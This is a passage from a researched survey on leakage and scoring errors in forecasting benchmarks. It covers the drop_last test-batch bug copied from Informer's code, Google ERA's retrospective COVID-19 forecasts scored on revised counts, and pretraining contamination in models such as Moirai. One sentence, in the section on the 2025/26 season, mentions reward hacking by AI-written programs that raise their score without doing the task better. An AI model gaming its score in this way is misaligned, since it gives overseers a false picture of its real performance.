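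The same check would not have exposed the leak in Trajectron++. Its original final error was 2.2 times its average error, close to the ratio of 2.0 for Social-GAN, an older model in the MGF comparison. The errors at the first two steps would have been far more informative, but the standard scores don't show them separately.

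## Test batches dropped by widely copied benchmark code

Some code leaves part of the test period out of the average error, which is a scoring error rather than leakage. The best-known example is a setting in the code of Informer, a 2021 forecasting model. Other researchers copied this setting into the code of many later models.

### The leftover batch

Neural networks process windows in groups called batches, since a graphics processor can handle many windows at once. In PyTorch, the software library that most of these models use, a "data loader" passes the batches to the model. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is smaller than the others. The loader keeps this batch if drop_last=False and discards it if drop_last=True.

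Dropping the last incomplete batch does little harm in training, because the loader shuffles the windows before each pass and so leaves out different ones each time. In testing, the loader keeps the windows in time order, so it always drops the latest ones. The batch size should affect only speed and memory during testing, but here it also determines how much of the test period is scored.

Dropping the last batch solved two problems. As *XCTFormer* (2026) explains, averaging the error within each batch and then averaging the results gives a short last batch as much weight as a full one. If 2,545 windows go into batches of 32, the last batch has only 17 windows, which would make up 1/80 of the score instead of about 1/150. The copied code also stacked the forecasts from all batches into one array, which fails if the batches differ in length. Joining the forecasts end to end before calculating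 the error would also avoid both problems, as would weighting each batch by its number of windows, which is what *XCTFormer* does.

### From Informer to FITS

The paper that introduced Informer, a transformer for long-range forecasting, also introduced the ETT datasets. Informer's code became a common starting point. By April 2025, GitHub users had made 1,193 linked copies of it, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. That count excludes people who copied files by hand or from a later model.

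One of the later models was FITS. Xu, Zeng and Xu (2023), in *FITS*, proposed a very small model, with about 10,000 parameters, that converts the lookback window into frequencies and extends them into the future. They compared it with larger models by copying the scores from the original papers. Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh then found that the FITS test loader was dropping its last batch. (Darlow also co-wrote *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024), which compares FITS with other simple forecasters.)

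Xu, Zeng and Xu traced the setting back to Informer. While preparing the final version of their ICLR 2024 paper, they posted a warning next to their code, with instructions for fixing the bug. It listed eight affected models: Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, FiLM, DLinear (which two of the three had helped to write), PatchTST, TimesNet and iTransformer. They later said TimesNet and iTransformer were unaffected, because the code for both uses a test batch size of 1, which never leaves an incomplete batch.

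The list was incomplete. *PSformer* (2024) reports the same setting in the test loaders of two more models, PDF and Time-LLM.

### ETTh2 at a horizon of 336 hours

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, a benchmark for forecasting methods, measured how much the setting matters. They used ETTh2, whose test period has 2,880 hours, and a horizon of 336 hours. The number of test windows is therefore

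2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545

With a batch size of 512, four full batches cover 2,048 windows, and the loader discards the other 497, or 19.5 per cent. The last window it keeps ends at hour 2,383, so the test score excludes the final 497 hours of the test period, almost three weeks.

The table gives the MSE that Qiu and colleagues obtained for three models at each batch size, with the number of windows dropped.

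| Batch size | Windows dropped | Share dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.7% | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 1.9% | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 4.4% | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 9.5% | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 19.5% | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

From the first row to the last, MSE falls by 17 per cent for PatchTST, 13 per cent for DLinear and 9 per cent for FEDformer. FEDformer has the lowest error at batch sizes of 1 and 32, and PatchTST has the lowest from 64 upwards.

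Qiu and colleagues call it inappropriate to drop these windows unless all methods use the same strategy. Their results suggest that a common strategy isn't enough. At each batch size, all three models lose the same windows, but which model wins still depends on the batch size the researcher chooses.

A larger batch size does not always drop more test windows. At a horizon of 720 hours, ETTh2 has 2,161 test windows, and batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 all drop the same 113. The share of windows dropped shrinks as the test period gets longer. ETTm2, the version of this dataset with a reading every 15 minutes, has 11,185 windows at a horizon of 336 steps, and a batch size of 512 drops 433 of them, or 3.9 per cent.

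#### The error on the dropped windows

The table contains enough information to work out how badly each model did on the windows that the loader dropped. This requires one assumption, that Qiu and colleagues tested the same trained model at every batch size, so that only the scoring changed. The total error over all windows is then the total over the kept windows plus the total over the dropped ones. For PatchTST at a batch size of 512:

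(2,545 × 0.4203 − 2,048 × 0.3483) / 497 = 0.72

The error on the dropped windows was therefore about twice the error on the rest. The same calculation gives 0.74 for DLinear and 0.57 for FEDformer. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table in the same way splits the test period into five stretches:

| Test windows, in order of time | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
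| Next 256 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Next 128 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Next 64 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Last 49 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0.91 |

All three models get steadily worse towards the end, which also supports the assumption. If Qiu and colleagues had trained a new network for each batch size, differences between training runs would probably have made the inferred errors rise and fall irregularly, especially in the last two rows, where a small change in the overall score greatly changes the inferred error.

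The forecasts in the last 113 windows all fall within the final 19 days of the test period, so those days must have been unusually hard to predict. Dropping these windows moves PatchTST from second place to first because it was the best of the three models on the first 2,048 windows and the worst on the last 113.

Dropping test batches does not necessarily lower the reported error. If the last weeks of a dataset are easier to forecast than the rest, dropping them makes the models look worse.

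### FITS before and after the fix

Xu, Zeng and Xu fixed their data loader and reran FITS and most of the competing models. The table compares the MSEs for the two hourly ETT datasets in their 2023 paper with the corrected ones they published in 2024.

| Dataset and horizon | PatchTST, 2023 | PatchTST, corrected | DLinear, 2023 | DLinear, corrected | FITS, 2023 | FITS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
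| ETTh1, 96 | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.372 |
| ETTh1, 192 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.443 | 0.408 | 0.404 |
| ETTh1, 336 | 0.422 | 0.440 | 0.429 | 0.446 | 0.429 | 0.427 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.440 | 0.504 | 0.427 | 0.424 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.338 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| ETTh2, 192 | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| ETTh2, 336 | 0.329 | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.414 | 0.340 | 0.354 |
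| ETTh2, 720 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.436 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 0.377 |

In the 2023 paper, FITS beat its best rival in three of these eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. After the correction, it won all eight. Its own scores hardly changed, apart from ETTh2 at 336 hours, where its error rose by 0.014 while PatchTST's rose by 0.038.

The bug can't account for all of the differences between the 2023 scores and the corrected ones. The rivals' 2023 scores came from other people's papers, while the corrected scores came from new training runs, so the two columns differ in more than the last batch. DLinear's error on ETTh2 at 96 hours fell from 0.338 to 0.282, probably because Xu, Zeng and Xu had lowered its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. At 720 hours, its error rose from 0.436 to 0.588. Even if the old score left out 113 windows, they would need an average error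 of about 3.3, nearly eight times the error on the rest, to explain the rise.

The new runs also favoured FITS because Xu, Zeng and Xu searched again for the best settings for their own model but kept the original settings for the others, apart from DLinear's learning rate. They left FiLM out of the new comparison because they could not reproduce its results. Rescoring one set of forecasts with and without the last batch, as in the TFB experiment, measures the bug's effect more cleanly.

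The correction did not always help FITS. On ETTm1, at a horizon of 336 steps, FITS originally had a slightly lower error than PatchTST (0.367 against 0.369). In the new runs, PatchTST had the lower error (0.365 against 0.366). Xu, Zeng and Xu reported this result along with those that favoured FITS. Both differences are small enough to have come from the random starting point of the training.

*SparseTSF* (2024), which proposes an even smaller model, similarly reports that the bug markedly improved scores on ETTh1 and ETTh2 when the batch size was large, but had little effect on other datasets. Its corrected table takes most of the rival models' scores from the FITS reruns, so it doesn't independently measure the bug's effect on those models.

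Even with the loader fixed, scores from different studies are not comparable. At a horizon of 336 hours on ETTh2, with no windows dropped, PatchTST's MSE is 0.420 in the TFB experiment and 0.367 in the FITS reruns. FEDformer's MSE is 0.412 in the TFB experiment, the lowest of the three models, and 0.508 in the FITS reruns, the highest. The studies used different settings, and some settings greatly affect the error. In *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, an audit of small forecasting models, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) found that lengthening the lookback window from 96 to 720 hours cut one model's average MSE on road traffic from 0.486 to 0.406.

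### How close the models are

A bug worth a few hundredths of MSE matters more because good models rarely beat bad ones by a wide margin. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks to search for good settings. They found that slight changes to the setup could overturn the usual claims of progress.

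Their preprint, *Position* (2025), gives detailed scores for five of the models. The papers that introduced these models had mostly reported clear wins. PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5 per cent of the comparisons in its own paper, TimeXer in 85.7 per cent, and TimeMixer in 81.2 or 93.8 per cent, depending on how its developers chose the settings. When Brigato and colleagues tuned all five models themselves and ranked them by MSE on each dataset, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer tied with an average rank of 2.93, followed by TimeMixer at 3.00 and DLinear at 3.21. Five equally good models would each be expected to have an average rank of 3.

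On ETTh2, the average MSE over the four standard horizons was as follows:

| Model | Average MSE on ETTh2 |
|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.374 |
| TimeXer | 0.377 |
| iTransformer | 0.378 |
| PatchTST | 0.379 |
| DLinear | 0.485 |

The first four models in this table are within 0.005 of one another. In the TFB experiment, a batch size of 512 lowered PatchTST's error at one horizon by 0.072. If the other three horizons were unaffected, that would lower a four-horizon average by 0.018, more than three times the gap between first and fourth place. A batch size of 128 would lower it by 0.011, about twice the gap. The bug could therefore move a model from fourth place to first if the other models were scored on the whole test period. DLinear is 0.1 behind, which is too far for the bug to make up.

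To show how easily a new model can appear to be the best, Brigato and colleagues built iPatch by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best average rank of the six models. They then applied the Friedman test, which compares the models' ranks across datasets, and found that chance alone would produce differences at least as large 95 per cent of the time. With only 14 datasets, the test can miss small real differences, and iPatch did beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 in a direct comparison. But a table of average scores would have given readers much more confidence in iPatch than the test result does.

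Leaving out test results on purpose can also change which model ranks first. Brigato and colleagues averaged the MSE of each of four models over six datasets, leaving out one horizon at a time. TimeXer came first with either the 96-step or the 192-step horizon removed, DLinear with the 336-step horizon removed, and iTransformer with the 720-step horizon removed. Readers can see which horizons a table omits, but they can detect a dropped batch only by reading the code or counting the forecasts, which in the ETTh2 example would come to 2,048 windows instead of 2,545.

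### Which code still drops the last batch

Some researchers adopted the fix quickly. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) cites the reports of the bug and sets drop_last to False, and *Aurora* (2025), which introduces a pretrained model, also addresses the bug. *PSformer* describes correcting PatchTST and PDF by "setting drop_last = True", but this is the faulty setting, so the wording is presumably a misprint. The paper also reproduces Time-LLM's published scores unchanged, with a warning that the bug may have affected them.

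In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test loaders in the official code for 16 sets of models and in the Time-Series-Library, a collection of reference implementations that many researchers use for comparisons. The library no longer drops the last test batch, and neither does the code for FITS, DLinear, SparseTSF and six others. The code for S-Mamba still has the setting that can drop the last batch, but it tests with a batch size of 1, so it skips no test data.

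The other six (RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch) still drop test windows by default. RLinear's developers last changed their code in September 2023, before the warning. But TimeKAN and xPatch appeared at conferences in 2025, after the warning, and Amplifier's developers updated their code as recently as March 2026.

xPatch deliberately keeps the setting so that its scores are comparable with published ones that have the same fault, and it directs readers to separate results without the setting. This is transparent, but it makes the scores only partly comparable. Two models with the same loader can still lose different numbers of windows if their batch sizes differ, and in the TFB experiment, the ranking changed even when the batch sizes were equal.

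Ait Yahia and colleagues chose the 16 sets of code for their relevance to small models, so six out of 16 is not an estimate for the whole field. Fixing the code also does not correct published scores. Some papers, including *SparseTSF*, contain one table from before the fix and another from after it. A researcher who copies a score from the earlier table brings the bug's effect into a new comparison without running any faulty code. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise using only the later tables.

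## AI-written COVID-19 forecasts scored on revised data

Code that scores every test window can still give a misleading result if the numbers in those windows changed after the forecast date. Health agencies and statistical offices often publish a figure quickly and correct it later, which is called a data revision. Anyone who downloads the series afterwards gets the corrected figures, so testing a model on them uses information that no forecaster had at the time.

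In May 2026, *Nature* published a study in which AI-written software forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions with an error score 11 per cent lower than the official ensemble's. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) attributes nearly all of that gain to data revisions.

### ERA and its COVID-19 forecasts

The software came from ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), a Google system first described in the preprint *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). The user gives a large language model a task, some data and a score to improve. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it and records its score. ERA then picks one of the programs so far and has the model rewrite it. ERA favours programs that scored well, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked. Because it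 keeps every program, it can return to an old one when a series of changes stops improving the score. Each COVID-19 search went through 2,000 programs.

The task came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. Every week, dozens of teams forecast new COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The hub combines their forecasts into an ensemble, which has usually been very hard to beat.

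Aygün and colleagues ran their test after most of the 2024/25 season was over. For every two weeks of the season, they ran a new search, chose the program with the best score on the preceding six weeks, and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. They called these forecasts Google Retrospective. Their average score of 25.9 beat the CDC ensemble's 29.1 and the score of every individual team in the comparison.

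### The weighted interval score

Hospitals need to know the most likely number of admissions and how high admissions could go in the coming weeks. Each forecast therefore consists of 23 quantiles: a median and the endpoints of 11 intervals around it. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score such forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS).

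Take an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome y with probability α. An 80 per cent interval has an α of 0.2. Its interval score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median, m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS(α)] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 admissions and a single 80 per cent interval, from 80 to 130. If 110 patients are admitted, the interval score is the width, 50, and the WIS is (5 + 5)/1.5 = 6.7. Lower scores are better. Widening the interval raises the score even when it contains the outcome, but a narrow interval is penalised more if it misses. The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe.

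The WIS is in the same units as the forecast, which here are admissions. A simple average over states therefore depends mostly on large states and weeks with many admissions.

### What a corrected count gives away

Hospitals send some reports late and correct others, so the first published count for a week is often wrong. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list incomplete initial observations, regular reporting delays and errors among the main difficulties of forecasting flu and COVID-19 admissions that season.

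In the example above, suppose the median of 100 came from repeating last week's final count, and the interval ran from 20 per cent below that count to 30 per cent above it. Suppose also that hospitals had reported only 70 of those 100 admissions by the forecast date. A team using the same rule in real time would have predicted 70, with an interval from 56 to 91. With an outcome of 110, the interval score is 35 + 10 × 19 = 225, and the WIS is (20 + 22.5)/1.5 = 28.3, more than four times worse than the same rule scores with the final count.

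Checking dates alone would not reveal this leak. The count describes a week before the forecast origin, so a chronological split correctly puts it in the lookback window, but the correction to the count came after the forecast origin.

The leak gives the largest relative reduction in error at short horizons. Suppose a series follows a random walk whose steps have variance 1, and the first published value has a reporting error that also has variance 1. A persistence forecast from that value has an MSE of 2 one step ahead and 5 four steps ahead. Using the corrected value instead lowers the MSE to 1 and 4, a reduction of half at one step and a fifth at four.

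The teams in the CDC ensemble had submitted their forecasts week by week, using whatever counts were available. Google Retrospective used a later download.

### What the original team and the referees checked

Aygün and colleagues disclosed this difference in their methods section, where they wrote that they used the data as of 1 May 2025 for the whole season, "thus ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". They did not estimate how much those differences mattered, and elsewhere they call the test a rigorous retrospective study.

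An outside forecaster raised the problem within days of the preprint, in the blog post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). The forecaster praised other parts of the work but was more reserved about the COVID-19 result, warning that models with strong historical scores had failed in real time, partly because reporting "gets backfilled or corrected after the fact".

According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, no referee asked which version of the counts the team had used. One referee worried that the gain might be an artefact of quiet periods, when a model can score well by predicting a low constant number with a narrow interval. The referee asked for charts of the forecasts and expected a gain of this size to be visible in them.

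The team added the charts and, in the caption, attributed the gain to "superior predictive accuracy across diverse temporal regimes, rather than statistical artifacts". The charts were a reasonable answer to the referee's question, but they showed only the final counts. Readers could see that Google's forecasts were closer to the outcome than the ensemble's, but not whether this was because of a better model or better data.

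### The re-analysis

Bracher and Funk found hints of the leak in those same charts. In Washington DC and Puerto Rico especially, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started well away from the last plotted count. A whole ensemble of experienced teams is unlikely to ignore the latest count so often, so the teams had more likely seen a different count from the one plotted.

Another clue is that forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28 per cent of the total difference in WIS between the ensemble and Google Retrospective. The average WIS for that date was 73 for the ensemble and 49 for Google Retrospective, and holiday counts are especially prone to revision. Without that date, Google Retrospective's gain over the ensemble for the season would have been about 9 per cent instead of 11.

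Bracher and Funk then obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues on request. For 1,430 combinations of state and week, they compared the last count available on the forecast date with its final value. In the nine cases with the largest absolute corrections, the average WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for Google Retrospective. Plots of these cases show the ensemble following unreliable early counts that Google's programs did not receive. These nine cases, 0.6 per cent of the total, produced 20 per cent of Google Retrospective's gain over the ensemble.

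To find out where the rest came from, they sorted all the cases by the size of the correction. The relative score below is Google's average WIS divided by the ensemble's, so a value under 1 means Google did better.

| Correction to the last count | Share of cases | Relative score | Relative score, this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
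| 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 25 to 380% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

They also sorted the cases by the number of admissions added or removed:

| Correction to the last count | Share of cases | Relative score | Relative score, this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 admissions | 27% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 to 10 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
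| 10 to 25 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 25 to 603 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Where the counts hardly changed, the two sets of forecasts were equally good. Google's advantage was greatest where the early counts were most misleading.

The last column makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from the largest corrections. Let w be the share of the ensemble's total WIS that came from cases with corrections above 25 per cent. Then

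0.93 × (1 − w) + 0.69 × w = 0.89

which gives a w of about 0.17. Google's score was 31 per cent lower in these cases, so they contributed 0.17 × 0.31, or about 0.05, of the overall gain of 0.11. That is roughly half the gain from 18 per cent of the cases. The same calculation for corrections of more than 25 admissions gives about three-quarters of the gain from 19 per cent of the cases. (Both shares are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.)

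### Whether sorting the cases proves the cause

Cases with large corrections may also differ from the others in other ways. They include holiday weeks, and a correction of more than 25 admissions is more likely in a large state or during a wave. If ERA's programs were better at forecasting these cases for an unrelated reason, the tables would show a similar pattern.

The equal scores at the other end may also have another explanation. Corrections of at most one admission are most common where there are few admissions. Much of the error there is due to chance, so any two competent models will score about the same. Sorting by percentage reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a count of zero that stays at zero also falls in the lowest group.

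The advantage also does not grow steadily with the size of the correction, since it is larger for corrections of 1 to 5 per cent than for those of 5 to 10 per cent. Bracher and Funk give no confidence intervals, and the 1,430 cases are far from independent because neighbouring states and consecutive weeks share the same epidemic. The tables cover only the last available count. Agencies revise earlier weeks too, which could explain why Google gained 8 per cent in cases where the last count had changed so little.

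A direct test would rerun the same programs with only the counts that were public on each forecast date. This is feasible because past versions of the data are archived, but Bracher and Funk did not do it. A complete test would also repeat ERA's searches, because ERA had used the later data to choose the programs.

Even so, the evidence for leakage is strong. The mechanism is known, the original team confirmed that it used later data, and the plotted forecasts show the ensemble starting from wrong counts. The 11 per cent figure is therefore no longer evidence that ERA forecast better than the ensemble. It is harder to tell whether ERA's true advantage that season was zero, slightly positive or slightly negative. Bracher and Funk still call it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

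A second possible leak makes even that tie uncertain. The peer review file lists the dates used to choose and test each program. For the tests that began on 16 November 2024, the six validation forecasts ran up to 9 November. A forecast dated 9 November covers four weeks, the last ending on 30 November. If ERA scored all four weeks of every validation forecast, as the table indicates, 6 of the 24 combinations of date and horizon had outcomes from 16 November or later. ERA would then have chosen the best of 2,000 programs partly by how well they matched outcomes that nobody could have known when the test began. Bracher and Funk do not discuss this overlap, and its effect on the score is unknown.

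The paper's other COVID-19 claim is that 14 ERA programs beat the ensemble. The best of the 14 had a WIS of 11.63, compared with 12.85 for the ensemble. This claim is based on forecasts from only three dates in April 2025, and Bracher and Funk did not re-analyse it.

Bracher and Funk promised to link to any reply from the original team, but their August 2026 manuscript contains no such link. The forecasts they received are now public.

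### The 2025/26 season in real time

Before the *Nature* paper appeared, Google's team had tested a newer version of ERA in a way that ruled out this leak. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports on forecasts of flu, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) that the team submitted during the 2025/26 season. Their ensemble of AI-written models "consistently matched or outperformed" the CDC hub ensembles. CDC (2026) lists Google's entry among the flu forecasts for 14 February, which confirms that the team submitted flu forecasts during the season.

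In the Google announcement *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that these forecasts had the best season-average score for all three viruses. Bracher and Funk agree that the system topped all three leaderboards and call its real-time performance convincing. Nicholas Reich, one of the study's authors, wrote the 2020 paper on the weighted interval score with Bracher.

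This success does not validate the 11 per cent figure, because the system had changed between the two seasons. In the retrospective study, ERA chose one program at a time, while the new version combined the forecasts of several. Martinson and colleagues also found in retrospective tests that optimising errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the task better.

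Performance relative to the ensemble also varies a great deal over time, and an approach can tie with the ensemble one winter and beat it the next without any change to its software. Google Retrospective beat the ensemble over the whole season, but on the three April 2025 dates its WIS was 14.39, about 12 per cent worse than the ensemble's. Aygün and colleagues told the referees that they had chosen those dates blindly and happened to pick a poor period.

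Because of the leak, the first test could not measure ERA's skill, though ERA may still have had some. The real-time result is much better evidence, but it covers only one season. The results for the three viruses are also not independent, because they come from the same winter and the same reporting system.

### Forecasting from counts that will change

A real-time forecaster can't see future corrections but can allow for them. In the random-walk example, suppose the value from the previous step is already final. It differs from the current level by one step, with variance 1, and the newly published value differs from the current level by a reporting error, also with variance 1. A forecaster who averages the two values starts with an error variance of 0.5, so the MSE one step ahead is 1.5. The MSE is 2 for a forecaster who uses only the new value and 1 for one who has the corrected value.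 Part of a leaky model's apparent advantage therefore depends on how well its competitors handle revisions.

Economists have studied the problem for decades, because agencies keep revising figures such as employment and national income. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a way to apply this work to pretrained forecasting models. The method, VINTAGE-TS, stores every value with the period it describes and the day it became available. An employment figure for January may appear in February, then be revised in March and again after an annual review. For a forecast made in late February, the software supplies only the February version.

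VINTAGE-TS builds on the pretrained model Chronos-2. Besides the current values, Chronos-2 receives how much and how many times each has been revised, and the time since publication. A small regression then adjusts its forecast to predict both the figure that the agency will publish first and the figure that will be in force 180 days later. Which one a user needs depends on whether they have to react to the first announcement or plan around the more mature figure. The best model may differ between the two, so a fair comparison has to state which figure the forecasts are scored against.

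The delay also affects training. A figure published in February has no 180-day value until August, so a model making a forecast in May can't use that value as a training label. Recomputing old training examples from today's download would leak such values into training, even if the test inputs were correct.

Ahmed has tested the method only on artificial data and reports no evidence yet that it improves real forecasts. The software can also put later revisions into the inputs to measure how much they change the score. Doing this with real hospital counts would estimate the effect of the leak more directly than sorting cases by the size of the correction.

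Other comparisons with disease-forecasting hubs need the same care. *Chronos-2* (2026) compares its pretrained model with the ensemble of RespiCast, a European hub for respiratory diseases, and reports that the model's short-term forecasts are competitive using only past case rates. Corrected counts help most at short horizons, so the comparison is fair only if the model receives the counts as they stood on each forecast date. Bracher and Funk note that many retrospective studies of hub data use the final counts and mention this only as a limitation. They recommend reconstructing the original data for every retrospective test, and point to new software that retrieves past versions and freezes them so that others can repeat the scoring.

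## Pretrained forecasting models tested on series they may have seen

Freezing old versions of a dataset controls what a model receives in its lookback window, but not what it learned during pretraining. Developers pretrain a time series foundation model on a large corpus of series. If the corpus included the test series, or similar series from the same months, the model may have learned part of the outcome before the test began. Its score can then overstate its forecasting ability even if the lookback window contains no future data.

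### Training, scoring and two kinds of leakage

Chronos is one of the first widely used pretrained forecasting models. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) summarises its published training setup. Chronos rescales each series, rounds the values to a fixed set of levels, called tokens, and learns to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word. Training ran for 200,000 steps, with 256 sequences per step. Each sequence had up to 576 values, 512 for the lookback window and 64 to predict. Nine-tenths of the sequences came from real series, either alone or in blends of two or three, and the rest were synthetic.

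Researchers test a pretrained forecasting model by giving it lookback windows from benchmark series and comparing its forecasts with the outcomes. They call this a zero-shot test because they do not first fit the model to those series. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a prominent benchmark for such tests, has 144,000 series from 23 datasets and uses the last tenth of each series as test data. This chronological split is enough for a model fitted to one series at a time, but test data still leaks if a pretrained model's developers included the whole series in its training corpus.

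Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct leakage, where the pretraining corpus contains the test series, from indirect leakage, where it does not but contains a correlated series covering the same dates. A model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American share prices in those weeks, even if its training data included none.

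Direct leakage is hard to avoid because model developers and benchmark designers draw on the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 models and found that only 6 per cent had never been used to train any of them. Some papers, for instance, use the ETT electricity transformer readings as a zero-shot test, although the model Lag-Llama was pretrained on them.

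Checking dataset names is not enough to find overlap, because the same data can appear under different names. A set of electricity readings from 370 customers appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. Another dataset, "Elecdemand", is a part of "Australian Electricity Demand" with every value divided by 1,000. Different datasets can also look the same. Two collections contain ride-hailing data from the same year and cite the same source, but one has Uber journeys and the other has Lyft journeys.

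### Correlated series from the same period

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on indirect leakage. Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro with a model trained on data from other transport in the city, including buses and trains, but not from the metro itself. When the training series stopped at the start of the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When they continued to the end of the test period, it was 248, or 43 per cent lower. These conditions were close to ideal for a leak, since nearly all the training series rose and fell with metro passenger numbers.

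Meyer and colleagues tested whether the effect survives in a more varied corpus by training a small transformer on 484 series and having it forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Most of the series recorded cash withdrawals and tourism, and seven were other share indices (the Dow Jones and six foreign ones). In one version of the training set, the indices stopped in December 2019, before the pandemic, while in the other they continued through December 2020. Neither version included the S&P 500.

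Up to 1 May 2020, the version trained with the later data had an average error of 190 index points, about 12 per cent lower than the 217 of the version trained without it. For the rest of the year their errors were nearly equal (108.7 with the later data and 108.3 without). Index values from the crash year made up less than 1 per cent of the training data.

The model can benefit without dates. If the S&P 500's lookback window resembles what other indices did just before they fell, the model can forecast a similar fall because it has learned how those indices continued. An entry in the M4 competition exploited overlapping series by searching for matches, whereas this model stores the match in its weights.

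The 12 per cent is an average over ten pairs of training runs, and the version with later data did better in eight of them. The mean difference was 27 points with a standard error of about 10, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain it. But all ten pairs forecast the same crash, and only the version with later data had been trained on a fall as steep as that of March 2020. Some of its advantage may come from having learned what a crash looks like, which a forecaster could legitimately learn from an earlier one. Adding the crash of 2008 to both training sets would help to separate this effect from leakage.

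Meyer and colleagues expect full-size foundation models to be more susceptible, because they can memorise more and their training data is more likely to contain a correlated series. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in such a model.

### Moirai with and without the benchmark's data

Aksu and colleagues could test the effect of direct leakage on Moirai, a foundation model from their own company, Salesforce, because the model's pretraining code is public. The original Moirai had trained on some of the datasets in GIFT-Eval, so they retrained it on a corpus without those datasets and tested both versions. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for five-minute traffic readings from Seattle, as Meyer and colleagues reproduce it. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one.

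| Moirai size | Short, original | Short, retrained | Medium, original | Medium, retrained | Long, original | Long, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Base | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Large | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The retrained models have similar errors at all three sizes, but the original models improve much more with size, as one would expect if larger networks memorise more.

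On the transport datasets in Meyer and colleagues' table, the original Moirai's error was lower by an average of 0.08 at short horizons, 0.15 at medium ones and 0.29 at long ones. The average advantage was 0.04 for the small model, 0.13 for the base model and 0.34 for the large one. The same six pairs of scores appear under two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out either set changes the averages a little, but they still rise with horizon and model size. The original model was better in 24 of the 30 distinct comparisons.

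These averages probably overstate the effect for the large model. Its biggest gap is on hourly traffic data at the long horizon, where it scored 0.49 with leaked data and 1.69 when retrained without it. The retrained base model scored 0.61 on the same task, so the retrained large model must have had some other problem. The two corpora also differ in more than the leaked data, and the comparison has no confidence intervals.

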